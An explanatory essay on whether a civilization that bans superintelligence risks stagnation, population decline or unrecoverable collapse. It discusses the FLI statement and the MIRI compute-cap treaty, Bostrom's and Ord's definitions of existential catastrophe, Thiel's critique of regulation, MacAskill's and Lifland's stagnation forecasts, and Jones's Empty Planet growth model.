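# Stagnation, population decline and unrecoverable collapse in a civilization that never builds superintelligence

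## What it would mean to forgo superintelligence, and what could go wrong

A tool-only civilization is one that uses AI as a tool under human direction and forgoes superintelligence, either permanently or for a very long time. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though many of the leading AI companies have said they intend to.

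People who want to forgo superintelligence mostly argue that no one knows how to control such a system and that losing control of it could mean human extinction. Critics can accept this and still object that a civilization that keeps AI as a tool faces other dangers. It could run short of researchers and new ideas until technology and living standards almost stop rising (stagnation). Its population could shrink for centuries. A war or pandemic could also destroy industrial society and leave survivors who never rebuild it (unrecoverable collapse). Growth economics, demography and the philosophy of existential risk all bear on how serious these dangers are, and some of that literature is much older than the current argument about AI.

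### Who proposes to stop short

The best-known text is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. In one sentence, the signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names among the first signers the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Another of the first signers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

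The statement is short, which leaves room to disagree about what it would require. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains that he signed it on a modest reading, under which developers may keep building ordinary AI and must stop only projects that might plausibly produce a superintelligence. Mowshowitz also reports the objections of the policy writer Dean Ball, who opposed the requirement to wait for proof of safety, though he would have let a flat "never" pass without comment. Ball could not see how existing research would proceed under such a requirement, and feared that enforcing it would take a global body with unchecked power.

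Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded FLI, had already made a longer case in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for closing "the Gates" to superintelligence and to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI at about human level across all cognitive domains) and building other kinds of AI instead.

Some of the 2026 proposals are much stricter. In March more than 900 people and 313 organizations signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which opposes a "race to replace" humans in their jobs, in caregiving and in decision-making. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill in the US Congress that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News,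 *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Unlike the bill, most of the other proposals leave a way to lift the restriction later.

### Three readings of "tool-only"

All these people want AI as a tool, but they don't all mean the same thing by that. An objection that defeats one version may not apply to another.

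On the **narrow-only** reading, society permits only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or the weather. FLI's announcement leans toward this reading when it recommends "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in health, energy, education, and beyond", although nothing in the Statement itself rules out a general model. The Sanders–Casar bill might also lead to a narrow-only society because it defines superintelligence broadly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. That threshold is much lower than outperforming everyone at everything. A general model that codes, drafts contracts and does mathematics as well as a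 competent professional could plausibly meet it, and banning such models would leave society with mostly narrow systems.

On the **frozen** reading, people keep the general models they have, at about the level of late 2026, and nobody may build more capable ones. The most detailed plan of this sort comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from misaligned AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would regulate AI training by the amount of computation it uses, measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations).

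- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the coalition prohibits a training run.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer needs approval and works under monitoring.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone may train without permission.

A cap on computation would not be enough by itself, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The plan therefore also restricts research into such algorithms. It confines any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to monitored sites, where inspectors can check that the owners are running existing models and not training new ones. The upper limit is strict even by the standards of 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times what a new model could use, though models already in service would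 remain in use. They expect the halt to last until researchers solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests, which could take decades, and they concede that it "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" until then.

On the **directed** reading, society permits strong general models as long as humans control what the models do. Aguirre's "Tool AI" comes closest to this. The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, says the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy, and would bar that combination until builders can guarantee that it is secure. A system strong in only two of the three would seem to be allowed, such as a brilliant and broadly informed one that acts only when a person tells it to. This version also involves some freezing, because Aguirre's conclusion asks for global limits that hold AI's general capability at approximately human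 level, with the option to go further after strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion. In the chapter on what to build instead, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre writes of not supplanting humanity "at least for a while".

Under the narrow-only rule, a country that is running out of scientists can use AI to speed up particular steps of research, but people still have to choose the problems, connect one field with another and make sense of the results. Under a freeze, it has general assistants that never improve, so it can get more out of them only by running more copies or learning to use them better. Under the directed rule, AI might do nearly all of the work, and the country would mainly be short of people able to direct and check it. The critics' worry about missing researchers is therefore strongest against narrow-only AI and weakest against directed AI. The order is reversed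 for the safety worry, because a capable general model is a shorter step from the superintelligence everyone has agreed not to build.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning: a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is that outcome when it happens. Bostrom classifies world wars and dark ages, even global ones, as "endurable" risks, provided that humanity eventually recovers.

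Bostrom sorted the outcomes into four classes. A *bang* is sudden extinction. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but humanity can never develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater capacities and longer lives. *Shrieks* and *whimpers* are outcomes in which a civilization reaches posthumanity but turns out badly, immediately in a shriek and gradually in a whimper.

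Both unrecoverable collapse and permanent stagnation are crunches. Bostrom's examples include a primitive society that never climbs back to present technology, a world government or other static social order that stops progress, and "technological arrest", where the next steps prove too hard for anyone to take. In 2002 Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and advised against letting it dominate anyone's thinking. But the advice came with a condition: if technological and economic development slowed down substantially, crunches would deserve a closer look. A tool-only civilization might well meet that condition, and on purpose. (The same paper ranks badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the likeliest bangs, and drops "gradual loss of human fertility" from the list as too improbable a cause of global ruin. Both sides of the present dispute can find something in it.)

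A reader with no wish to become posthuman may not see a crunch as much of a loss. Bostrom's later definition of existential risk is easier to accept. As quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, it covers threats of premature extinction and threats to humanity's "potential for desirable future development". Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also made permanent stagnation a separate class, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity (roughly, the greatest feasible productive power and control over nature). This class includes unrecovered collapse and "plateauing", in which progress levels off permanently, perhaps somewhat above today's level.

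Toby Ord, another philosopher, defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) classifies these catastrophes by the kind of future they lock humanity into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilization survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible state with hardly anything of value (unrecoverable dystopia).

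Stagnation fits this scheme less obviously than collapse does, because most people would hardly call a peaceful, well-fed society with unchanging technology a dystopia. Yet Ord holds, in a passage that Convergence Analysis reproduces, that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, then anything that locks in the present state is an existential catastrophe. His example is "an irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress". To fit that example, a tool-only civilization would have to give up technological progress in general, and do so irrevocably. A prohibition with conditions for lifting it is revocable, at least on paper, and the proposals above give up one technology and are meant to let the rest keep advancing.

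Ord also divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. If a contented tool-only civilization is a dystopia at all, it is one that most of its people want. Whether it is one depends on moral theory, as the EA Forum's entry on dystopia points out. For a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness, even a world where everyone forever lives as well as today's most privileged people might be a dystopia, because so much more happiness was attainable.

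Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions and finds the same dependence at a deeper level. One of the examples is very close to unrecoverable collapse: nuclear war or a pandemic reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence, and advanced civilization never re-emerges. On a "totalist" view, which scores a future by the summed welfare of everyone who ever lives, the loss is enormous, since it includes all the good lives that never happen. On "person-affecting" views, making people better off matters much more than making more people, so it is less clear how bad even extinction would be. Greaves also notes a practical difficulty with defining catastrophe only by how things actually turn out. If the definition requires permanence, no one living through the event can be certain that it qualifies. This is especially a problem for stagnation,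 because people living through two hundred years without growth would have a hard time telling whether they were at the start of a permanent plateau or in a long pause before growth resumes.

### Fertility and replacement

Discussing the second danger, a shrinking population, requires two terms from demography. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The replacement rate is the fertility rate that keeps a population constant without migration. It is a little above two, about 2.1 where few children die, because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children.

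In a country with a replacement rate of 2.1 and a total fertility rate of 1.4, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before. If 900,000 babies are born there this year, they will have about 600,000 children, who will have 400,000, who will have 267,000. With thirty years to a generation, that takes ninety years. After ten generations, or three centuries, only about 16,000 babies are born each year.

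Small shortfalls also compound. A fertility rate of 1.9, slightly below replacement, reduces births by more than 60% over the same ten generations. The total population reacts late because large older generations are still alive while the smaller new ones are born. A country can therefore stay below replacement for decades before its population shrinks, though its average age rises in the meantime. None of this is a forecast, since the total fertility rate describes current behavior, which may change.

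### How the dangers could feed one another

Fewer people means fewer potential researchers, and probably fewer new ideas. The economist Charles Jones showed that in standard growth models, living standards level off when population keeps shrinking, which is known as the Empty Planet result. So a low birth rate could bring on stagnation even without a ban on technology. AI could most directly break the link between a shrinking population and fewer new ideas, if it can do the missing researchers' work.

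Slow progress then leaves a civilization exposed for longer to the background hazard, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that this hazard is one in a thousand. A civilization that needs a century to develop good defenses against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and similar threats has about a 90% chance of surviving that long. If it needs a thousand years, the chance falls to about 37%. This comparison assumes that progress lowers the hazard, but progress also created much of it. Bostrom doubts that there were any significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from a large asteroid or comet impact.

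A smaller society may also be more fragile. Some industries need thousands of specialists and a very large market, and a world with a tenth of today's people might support one factory where there are now ten. A single war or epidemic could then eliminate a whole branch of technology. A smaller population would, however, use up its resources more slowly. If industrial society did collapse, rebuilding would start with few people and, as Bostrom warned, without the most easily exploitable coal, oil and minerals, which earlier generations have already used. If enough of the written record remained, the survivors could read how earlier generations industrialized, an advantage the first industrializers lacked.

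## The argument that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe

One argument against a tool-only civilization applies even if that civilization never collapses or shrinks. Humanity might forgo superintelligence and live on in reasonable comfort at roughly its present level of technology. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do today, may still count this as a disaster, because they think almost everything of value lies in the future and a stagnant civilization would never achieve it.

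Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Future people matter morally, there could be an enormous number of them, and what people do now affects how (and whether) they live.
2. Most of that potential value depends on technology far beyond today's, such as settlements around other stars and protection against disasters that strike a whole planet.
3. Humans can't develop this technology without advanced AI, because the problems of science and coordination are too hard for them.
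4. So without advanced AI humanity stays on Earth, exposed to natural disasters, until one of them kills everyone.
5. What humanity has achieved by then is such a small part of what was possible that the loss is about as great as if it had gone extinct this century.

In one illustration, humanity survives for another 100,000 years at roughly 21st-century levels of welfare, until a supervolcano or an asteroid ends it, and realizes one billionth of its potential. The difference between a billionth and nothing is negligible compared with a future that realizes half. Proponents can accept that misaligned AI is dangerous. Some conclude only that a pause has a downside its supporters leave out, and that society should advance beneficial AI and build safeguards at the same time.

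### Whether a great future needs superintelligence

The argument depends mostly on the claim that humans can't reach technological maturity without advanced AI. On one reading, this is true by definition, because superintelligence is presumably one of the capabilities that make up technological maturity in Bostrom's sense. But a civilization that had settled a thousand star systems and cured every disease would hardly have squandered its potential just because it lacked superintelligence. Proponents therefore need the factual claim that a civilization can't develop the other capabilities without it.

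They usually argue for a weaker claim. By "advanced AI" they tend to mean any system that can at least make plans, act on them and understand its strategic situation. That bar is well below superintelligence, and on the frozen or directed reading, a tool-only civilization could keep some systems that meet it. So the argument works best against allowing only narrow AI.

It does have one good example against the directed reading. The nearest star system is about 4.4 light-years away, so a probe there would wait almost nine years for an answer from Earth. A machine building a settlement there would therefore have to make its own decisions. Aguirre's rule against combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy seems to exclude such a machine. It would still allow a crewed ship, if building one is possible.

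Proponents also often point to projects that would take unaided humans thousands of years, but these projects are slow rather than impossible, and on a longtermist view such a delay matters little. The *End Notes* to philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a popular case for longtermism, suggest that Earth will remain habitable for humans for perhaps 500 million years. A delay of 10,000 years would use up one part in 50,000 of that time. The loss is near total only if progress stops for good or humanity dies out before the projects are finished.

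Natural disasters are a weak reason to expect the second. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the total natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have roughly a 90% chance of surviving the next 100,000 years and would last about a million years on average, ten times as long as in the illustration. Some defenses also don't seem to need superintelligence. In 2022, NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, though nobody has a comparable defense against a supervolcano. The threats that MacAskill worries about most for this century are human-made, mainly engineered pathogens, automated weapons and technologies nobody has thought of yet. A slow civilization would have to survive those too, and the argument is stronger if it includes them.

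The one-billionth figure is only an illustration, and the true fraction could be almost anything. A population of 8 billion lasting 100,000 years would live 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> years of human life.

- If the alternative is the same population living on Earth for 500 million years, stagnation followed by extinction realizes 1 part in 5,000 of the potential.
- If the alternative is 10 billion people around each of 100 billion stars for a hundred trillion years (a scenario that MacAskill mentions in passing), the potential is 10<sup>35</sup> years of life, and stagnation realizes less than a hundredth of a billionth of a billionth of it.

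The size of the loss from permanent stagnation depends almost entirely on whether humanity could otherwise settle the galaxy, and on whether the people who would live there count morally. Someone who doesn't add up welfare across all the people who might ever exist can reject this calculation, and many people would accept a civilization that stayed comfortable but stopped advancing.

Even a longtermist who accepts the sum should be careful with it. Let *s* be the chance that building superintelligence soon leads to a future worth half of humanity's potential. Let *r* be the chance that a civilization which forgoes it now reaches an equally good future anyway, by another route or after changing its mind. If *r* is zero, building has the higher expected value whenever

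*s* × 0.5 > 0.000000001,

that is, whenever the chance of success is better than 1 in 500 million. Taken literally, then, the figure tells a longtermist to build superintelligence even if it is 99.9999% likely to kill everyone. Few longtermists would go along with that, and they don't have to. Once *r* is as high as 1%, forgoing superintelligence is worth about 1% of that good future, and building has to have a better than 1% chance of success to beat it. The billionth no longer makes any difference. What matters is whether *s* is greater than *r*, and *r* depends on how permanent the renunciation is and on what the civilization can do in the meantime.

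The value of the good future is also disputed. The figure of half matches Ord's view. By MacAskill's account, Ord gives humanity about even odds of reaching something close to the best possible future if it avoids major catastrophe over the next few centuries. MacAskill puts the expected value of civilization's continuation at less than 1% of the value of the best feasible future. That is far below half, though even 1% is ten million times larger than a billionth.

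The lost-potential argument is strongest against a ban that nobody can ever lift. Most actual proposals include conditions for lifting the ban, so their critics have to show that a temporary ban would tend to become permanent. Peter Thiel has suggested how that could happen.

### Thiel's fear of a stagnant world order

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, objects on political grounds to halting AI, and is concerned more with decades than with millions of years. Since 2011 he has argued publicly that technological growth slowed in the 1970s and that the economy stagnated as a result, according to the introduction to The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*. He makes an exception for computers, the internet, mobile phones, cryptocurrency and "maybe now AI".

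In *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), a December interview in The Spectator, Thiel complained that a few big companies could capture most of the returns from AI, and that it would probably replace more human labor than it assisted. He didn't expect it to be big enough to solve the US budget deficit. But he said "we would be out of our minds not to take it" if society has "no other vector of growth".

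Thiel cares so much about growth because he expects politics to deteriorate without it. He thinks a country that can't do more with less ends up with "runaway deficits or extremely cruel rationing". He also thinks fear explains part of the slowdown. In his telling, nuclear weapons made people wonder whether science had taken a dangerous direction, and from the 1970s on they tried to regulate it and slow it down. He told The Spectator that the result is "this really lame world where nothing happens". That world may be harder to blow up, but his instinct is to push back against it.

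Thiel also argues that stagnation leads to tyranny. As The Catholic Herald (2026) reconstructs his argument, technological advance keeps renewing the structures that sustain several rival powers. When people grow afraid of technology and stop producing it, the renewal stops, and eventually only one power is left. In a 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel described a more direct mechanism. He argued that people who worry about nuclear war, engineered viruses or AI are implicitly asking for an undemocratic world state, because only such a state could stop those technologies everywhere. He considers a totalitarian world government as big an existential risk as the others, since "you can't reverse it".

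During 2026 Thiel put this in increasingly religious terms, as a theory of the Antichrist, the false savior of Christian prophecy. That summer he and Sam Wolfe published the theory in First Things as *The Pope and the Antichrist*. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the essay's Antichrist is a benevolent administrator who appeals to safety and existential risk to justify sweeping authority. In Thiel's theory, AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky unwittingly help the Antichrist by campaigning for the treaties and moratoriums that a future world ruler would need.

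Around the same time, at the Aspen Ideas Festival, Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV of inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*). In closed lectures in Nashville in September and October, Thiel cast regulation as a path to "one world government". He said that effective altruism, the movement most closely associated with longtermism, "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports both remarks from recordings that Politico obtained.

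A reader who doesn't share the theology can set it aside. A post on the EA Forum, *EA as Antichrist*, offers a secular version:

- Would-be totalitarians often claim that they need power to protect society from some great threat. People should therefore be suspicious when someone demands costly action against a threat that is not actually so big.
- AI is such a case, because it won't be all that transformative.
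- Regulating it is costly, because AI seems to be the only source of technological growth in the near future, and without growth people fight over a fixed pool of resources.
- So society should accept more risk from new technology in exchange for growth.

The worry about enforcement is partly justified. The plan by Scher and colleagues would put inspectors in every large computing cluster, and Dean Ball, who does not invoke the Antichrist, also feared a global body with unchecked power. But a treaty on one technology falls far short of a world government. International inspectors have monitored nuclear material in many countries for decades without ending the rivalry between the great powers. A ban on superintelligence would also let other technology advance, including most of the AI that Thiel wants to use for growth. His argument applies better to regulation that spreads from one field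 to the next, as he thinks it did after nuclear weapons.

The reconstruction also assumes that AI is fairly unimpressive, which hurts Thiel's conclusion as much as it helps. In the Hoover interview he compared AI to the internet in the late 1990s. If that is about right, extinction is unlikely, but a society that forgoes superintelligence loses only something on the scale of the internet, which is far less than most of the future's value. If superintelligence is worth most of that value, it is powerful enough to be a real danger. Thiel therefore can't easily claim both that the danger is small and that the loss is enormous. He could reply that the end of growth is enough to start a political decline, even without an enormous loss. That reply depends heavily on whether AI really is the last source of growth.

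*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) disputes that, arguing that Thiel has a narrow and romantic idea of progress and misses how small advances combine into large changes. If so, a tool-only civilization can make more progress than he allows.

Superintelligence would also be very useful to a government that wanted to rule the world forever. MacAskill, who worries more about bad values becoming locked in than about misaligned AI taking over, names AGI as the mechanism that could make such a lock-in permanent. In a stagnant world without AGI, he expects culture to keep changing over thousands of years until some society restarts growth. *EA as Antichrist* quotes Thiel himself granting that computers allow more powerful forms of "Leninist" control, such as face recognition that tracks people everywhere.

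Lichtenberg makes a more personal criticism, that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. The resemblance is a good reason to check Thiel's argument closely, but it doesn't refute the argument.

### How likely stagnation is, and how long it might last

MacAskill treats stagnation as a long interruption from which humanity would probably recover. He considers it bad because people would face the risks of that period and then, after growth resumed, every danger that stagnation had postponed. The society that restarted growth might also have much worse values than today's.

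For the years to 2100, MacAskill distinguishes four paths for the world economy and gives each a probability:

- growth slows, tending towards stagnation: 35%;
- growth becomes faster than it has been, perhaps because of AI: 30%;
- growth continues at about the pace of the last hundred years, 2–4% a year: 25%;
- a global catastrophe kills billions of people: 10%.

MacAskill considers stagnation the most likely of the four because he expects ideas to get harder to find while the number of people looking for them stops growing. He warned that he expected to disagree with several of his numbers by the time the book came out.

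On the length of stagnation, MacAskill offers a small calculation. Even someone who is 90% sure that it would last only a couple of centuries, and gives just a 10% chance to ten thousand years, should expect it to last more than a thousand years:

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 180 + 1,000 = 1,180 years.

About 85% of that expected length comes from the 10% chance that stagnation lasts 10,000 years rather than 200. If the chance of the long case is 5%, the expected length falls to 690 years, and at 1% it falls to 298. If the long case keeps its 10% chance but lasts 100,000 years, the expected length is 10,180 years, of which the short case contributes only 180. Whether stagnation would last for centuries or millennia therefore depends on whether anything could hold back every society on Earth for ten thousand years.

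MacAskill suggests several ways stagnation could last, even though only one country has to restart growth, at any time, and with enough different cultures one of them probably would. The world already shares a global culture to a considerable extent, and if that culture turned against science, perhaps under a world government, there might be no outliers left. Population decline would make it harder for an outlier to restart growth. Its population would have to grow for hundreds of years before the extra people made it any richer, so it would need some other reason to have so many children. Repeated catastrophes might also end each new attempt.

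In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) replied that both numbers are too high. He put the chance of stagnation this century at 5%. The combined forecast of five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group he belongs to, was also 5%, with individual answers ranging from 1% to 10%. Lifland put the expected length of stagnation at 600 years, with less than a 2% chance of it lasting 10,000 years or more. Taking both differences together, he thought MacAskill overestimated the extinction risk from stagnation by a factor of about ten.

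| | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation this century | 35% | 5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | about 33% (implied) | 80% |
| Stagnation this century if there is no transformative AI | about 52% (implied) | 25% |
| Expected length of stagnation | more than 1,000 years | 600 years |
| Chance that it lasts 10,000 years | 10% (in the illustration) | under 2% |

The biggest reason for the gap is AI. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Lifland gave it an 80% chance of arriving this century, barring an earlier catastrophe. A world that gets it doesn't stagnate, so his estimate leaves at most a 20% chance of stagnation.

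Lifland also pointed to human cloning and genetic enhancement, which are feasible or nearly so and are held back mainly by taboos. He argued that at least some countries would try them if stagnation began to look likely, since success might make a country a world power. MacAskill agrees in his notes about the technical feasibility, and quotes a scientist who had helped clone monkeys as saying that no technical barrier to human cloning remained. Lifland also suspected that official statistics understate how productive research still is.

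Lifland thought the world was much more diverse than MacAskill's account of long stagnation requires, and put the chance of it becoming culturally uniform and staying so for millennia below 5%. A few cultures with high birth rates would be enough to end the stagnation, because they would eventually make up most of the population. Of the possible causes of very long stagnation, Lifland took repeated catastrophes most seriously. He thought preventing them or preparing to rebuild was a better response than keeping technology advancing.

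### What a ban does to Lifland's reply

Lifland was estimating what would happen in a world free to build whatever AI it could. Most of his optimism depends on transformative AI, which a tool-only civilization has decided not to build. Dividing his 5% chance of stagnation by the 20% chance he leaves for no transformative AI gives a 25% chance of stagnation in worlds without it. MacAskill's figures imply 35 out of 67, or about 52%. Their estimates differ by a factor of seven for the world as it was in 2022, but only by a factor of about two for a world without transformative AI.

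Both conditional figures fit a ban imperfectly. When Lifland wrote, a world without transformative AI by 2100 was mostly one in which AI research had disappointed. A civilization that stopped now would already have capable general models, unless its ban allowed only narrow AI, and it might use them to achieve something transformative while staying well short of superintelligence. That is a reason to put the risk of stagnation below 25%. But both figures cover only this century, and a civilization under a permanent ban would face the risk in every later century too. If the risk were an independent 25% in each century, the chance of stagnating within three centuries would be 58%.

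A ban that covered only superintelligence would leave cloning and genetic enhancement legal. But a world cautious enough to forgo superintelligence for good may be as cautious about redesigning children. The results would also come slowly, since even a very gifted child takes about twenty-five years to become a researcher.

Lifland's point about outliers is that one ambitious society can normally end stagnation for everyone. Under a ban, the fastest way to do that is to build superintelligence, which every other country has agreed to prevent, so the society would have to restart growth by some slower route. A ban that holds for thousands of years would also require the lasting worldwide uniformity that Lifland considered so unlikely, without the AGI that MacAskill thought could make a lock-in permanent. If they are right, a ban is unlikely to cause ten thousand years of stagnation, because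 some country would probably break it long before then. That country would be building superintelligence in defiance of everyone else, quite possibly in secret and in a hurry.

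## The argument that a shrinking population would end economic growth

MacAskill forecasts stagnation partly because he expects the number of people looking for new ideas to stop growing. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) found that living standards would level off if that number kept falling instead, which is known as the Empty Planet result.

The premise of a shrinking population looks plausible for the near future. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick judge that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). But nobody knows how birth rates will change over the centuries that matter here. The result also assumes that people do the research. Jones notes that AI might produce enough ideas to keep growth going, but a tool-only civilization has given up the AI that could most obviously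 produce them.

### Why living standards depend on the number of people

Economists call ideas *nonrival* because any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas only one user at a time can have a barrel of oil or an hour of a surgeon's attention. In slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Jones (2021) gives the example of the mRNA vaccine for COVID-19. Once somebody had invented it, everyone could use the invention.

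Suppose a population doubles, along with its farms, factories and tools. Output doubles too, which alone would leave income per person unchanged. But the additional people also come up with ideas that everyone can use, so income per person rises.

Ideas cross borders, so a Dane can use inventions from all over the world, and Denmark can be richer than India despite having far fewer people. Long-run growth depends on the combined population of all the countries that create ideas, so a single country can shrink for a long time without much harm to its growth if the others don't.

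### Jones's equations

The version of the model that most growth economists would recognize has three equations:

*Y* = *A*<sup>σ</sup>*N*

*Ȧ*/*A* = α*N*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>

*N* = *N*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−η*t*</sup>

- *Y* is total output, *N* is the number of people and *A* is the stock of ideas. The exponent σ (sigma) sets how strongly ideas raise output.
- *Ȧ* is the amount by which the stock of ideas grows per year, so *Ȧ*/*A* is its growth rate. The constant α (alpha) sets how good people are at finding ideas.
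- λ (lambda) sets how much extra people add to discovery. If it is 1, twice as many people make ideas grow twice as fast. If it is less than 1, they get in one another's way or duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If it is 3, then each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same number of people can make it grow only an eighth as fast.
- η (eta) is the yearly rate at which the population shrinks, *N*<sub>0</sub> is today's population, *t* is the number of years from now and *e* is about 2.718.

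The equation for *Ȧ*/*A* is the idea production function. Jones simplifies it by assuming that everyone works and occasionally has an idea, rather than treating researchers as a separate profession.

Dividing total output by the number of people gives income per person, *y* = *A*<sup>σ</sup>, which doesn't include population. A smaller population therefore doesn't directly make anyone poorer, and because knowledge is never lost in this model, income per person can never fall. All the harm comes from the absence of ideas that people who were never born would have had.

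### The Empty Planet result

To derive the result, put the shrinking population into the idea production function:

*Ȧ*/*A* = α*N*<sub>0</sub><sup>λ</sup>*e*<sup>−λη*t*</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>

Two things now slow growth down. There are fewer and fewer people, and ideas get harder and harder to find. Multiplying both sides by *A*<sup>β</sup> and integrating from today to year *t* gives

(*A*/*A*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>β</sup> = 1 + (β*g*/λη)(1 − *e*<sup>−λη*t*</sup>),

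where *A*<sub>0</sub> is today's stock of ideas and *g* is the rate at which it is growing today. As the years pass, *e*<sup>−λη*t*</sup> goes to zero, and the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling *A*\*:

*A*\*/*A*<sub>0</sub> = (1 + β*g*/λη)<sup>1/β</sup>

With σ = 1, λ = 1, β = 3, initial growth in ideas of 1% a year and a population shrinking by 1% a year, β*g*/λη is 3. Income per person then levels off at 4<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.6, times today's level.

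If a population shrinks by 1% a year and does one unit of research this year, it will do 0.99 units next year, about 0.98 the year after, and so on. This endless series adds up to 100 units, so however long the population lasts, it will never do more research than today's population would do in a century.

Jones puts the ceiling at 60–90% above today's income. The upper figure comes from λ = ¾ and β = 2, which fit the same case studies of research productivity, though economists dispute how well those studies measure β. Faster initial growth also raises the ceiling. In the 2021 slides, it is 1.9 times today's income instead of 1.6 when initial growth is 2%.

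Jones also works out the case in which ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). Income would then grow exponentially forever if the population stayed constant, but if the population shrank by 1% a year, income would level off at about 2.7 times today's level. A shrinking population therefore puts a ceiling on income whether or not ideas get harder to find, but the ceiling is much lower if they do.

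A low value of λ raises the ceiling. In one version of the model in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), knowledge advances with the square root of the number of researchers, so λ = ½. Researchers in a large community spend nearly all their time catching up with one another, and with 10,000 of them, only about 1% of their work is innovation. If extra researchers add so little, losing some slows progress only slightly. With β still at 3, the ceiling rises to about 1.9 times today's income.

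A shrinking society could also move more of its people into research. If it immediately increased its research effort tenfold, the ceiling in the worked example would rise from 1.6 to 3.1 times today's income. That would be a big gain, but the share of people doing research cannot rise above 100%.

If the population shrinks by 1% a year, half of the remaining growth would come within 50 to 75 years, depending on the pair of values used for λ and β. (Jones gives 85 to 133 years, but those figures match a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year.) The ceiling applies to countries at the technological frontier. Poorer countries could keep growing for a long time by adopting what richer ones already know.

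### A shrinking population and a small one

The table compares the worked example with a population that stays at 8 billion. Incomes are multiples of today's.

| Years from now | Population if it shrinks by 1% a year | Income per person if it shrinks | Income per person if it stays at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.9 billion | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| 200 | 1.1 billion | 1.53 | 1.91 |
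| 500 | 54 million | 1.58 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 360,000 | 1.59 | 3.14 |

With a constant population, living standards take 100 years to reach the level that they only approach with a shrinking one, and then they keep rising without limit. Their growth slows, though, from 1% a year today to 0.25% after a century and 0.03% after a thousand years. People would hardly notice growth of 0.03%, so this arguably counts as stagnation too.

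In this model, income can keep growing at a steady rate only if the population keeps growing. The long-run growth rate of income is λσ/β times that of the population, so if the population grows by 1% a year, income grows by about a third of a percent a year. Jones attributes the faster growth of the past century to sources that can't last, such as rising levels of schooling. So on these assumptions, a civilization that relies on human researchers would have very slow economic growth even if its birth rate recovered to replacement.

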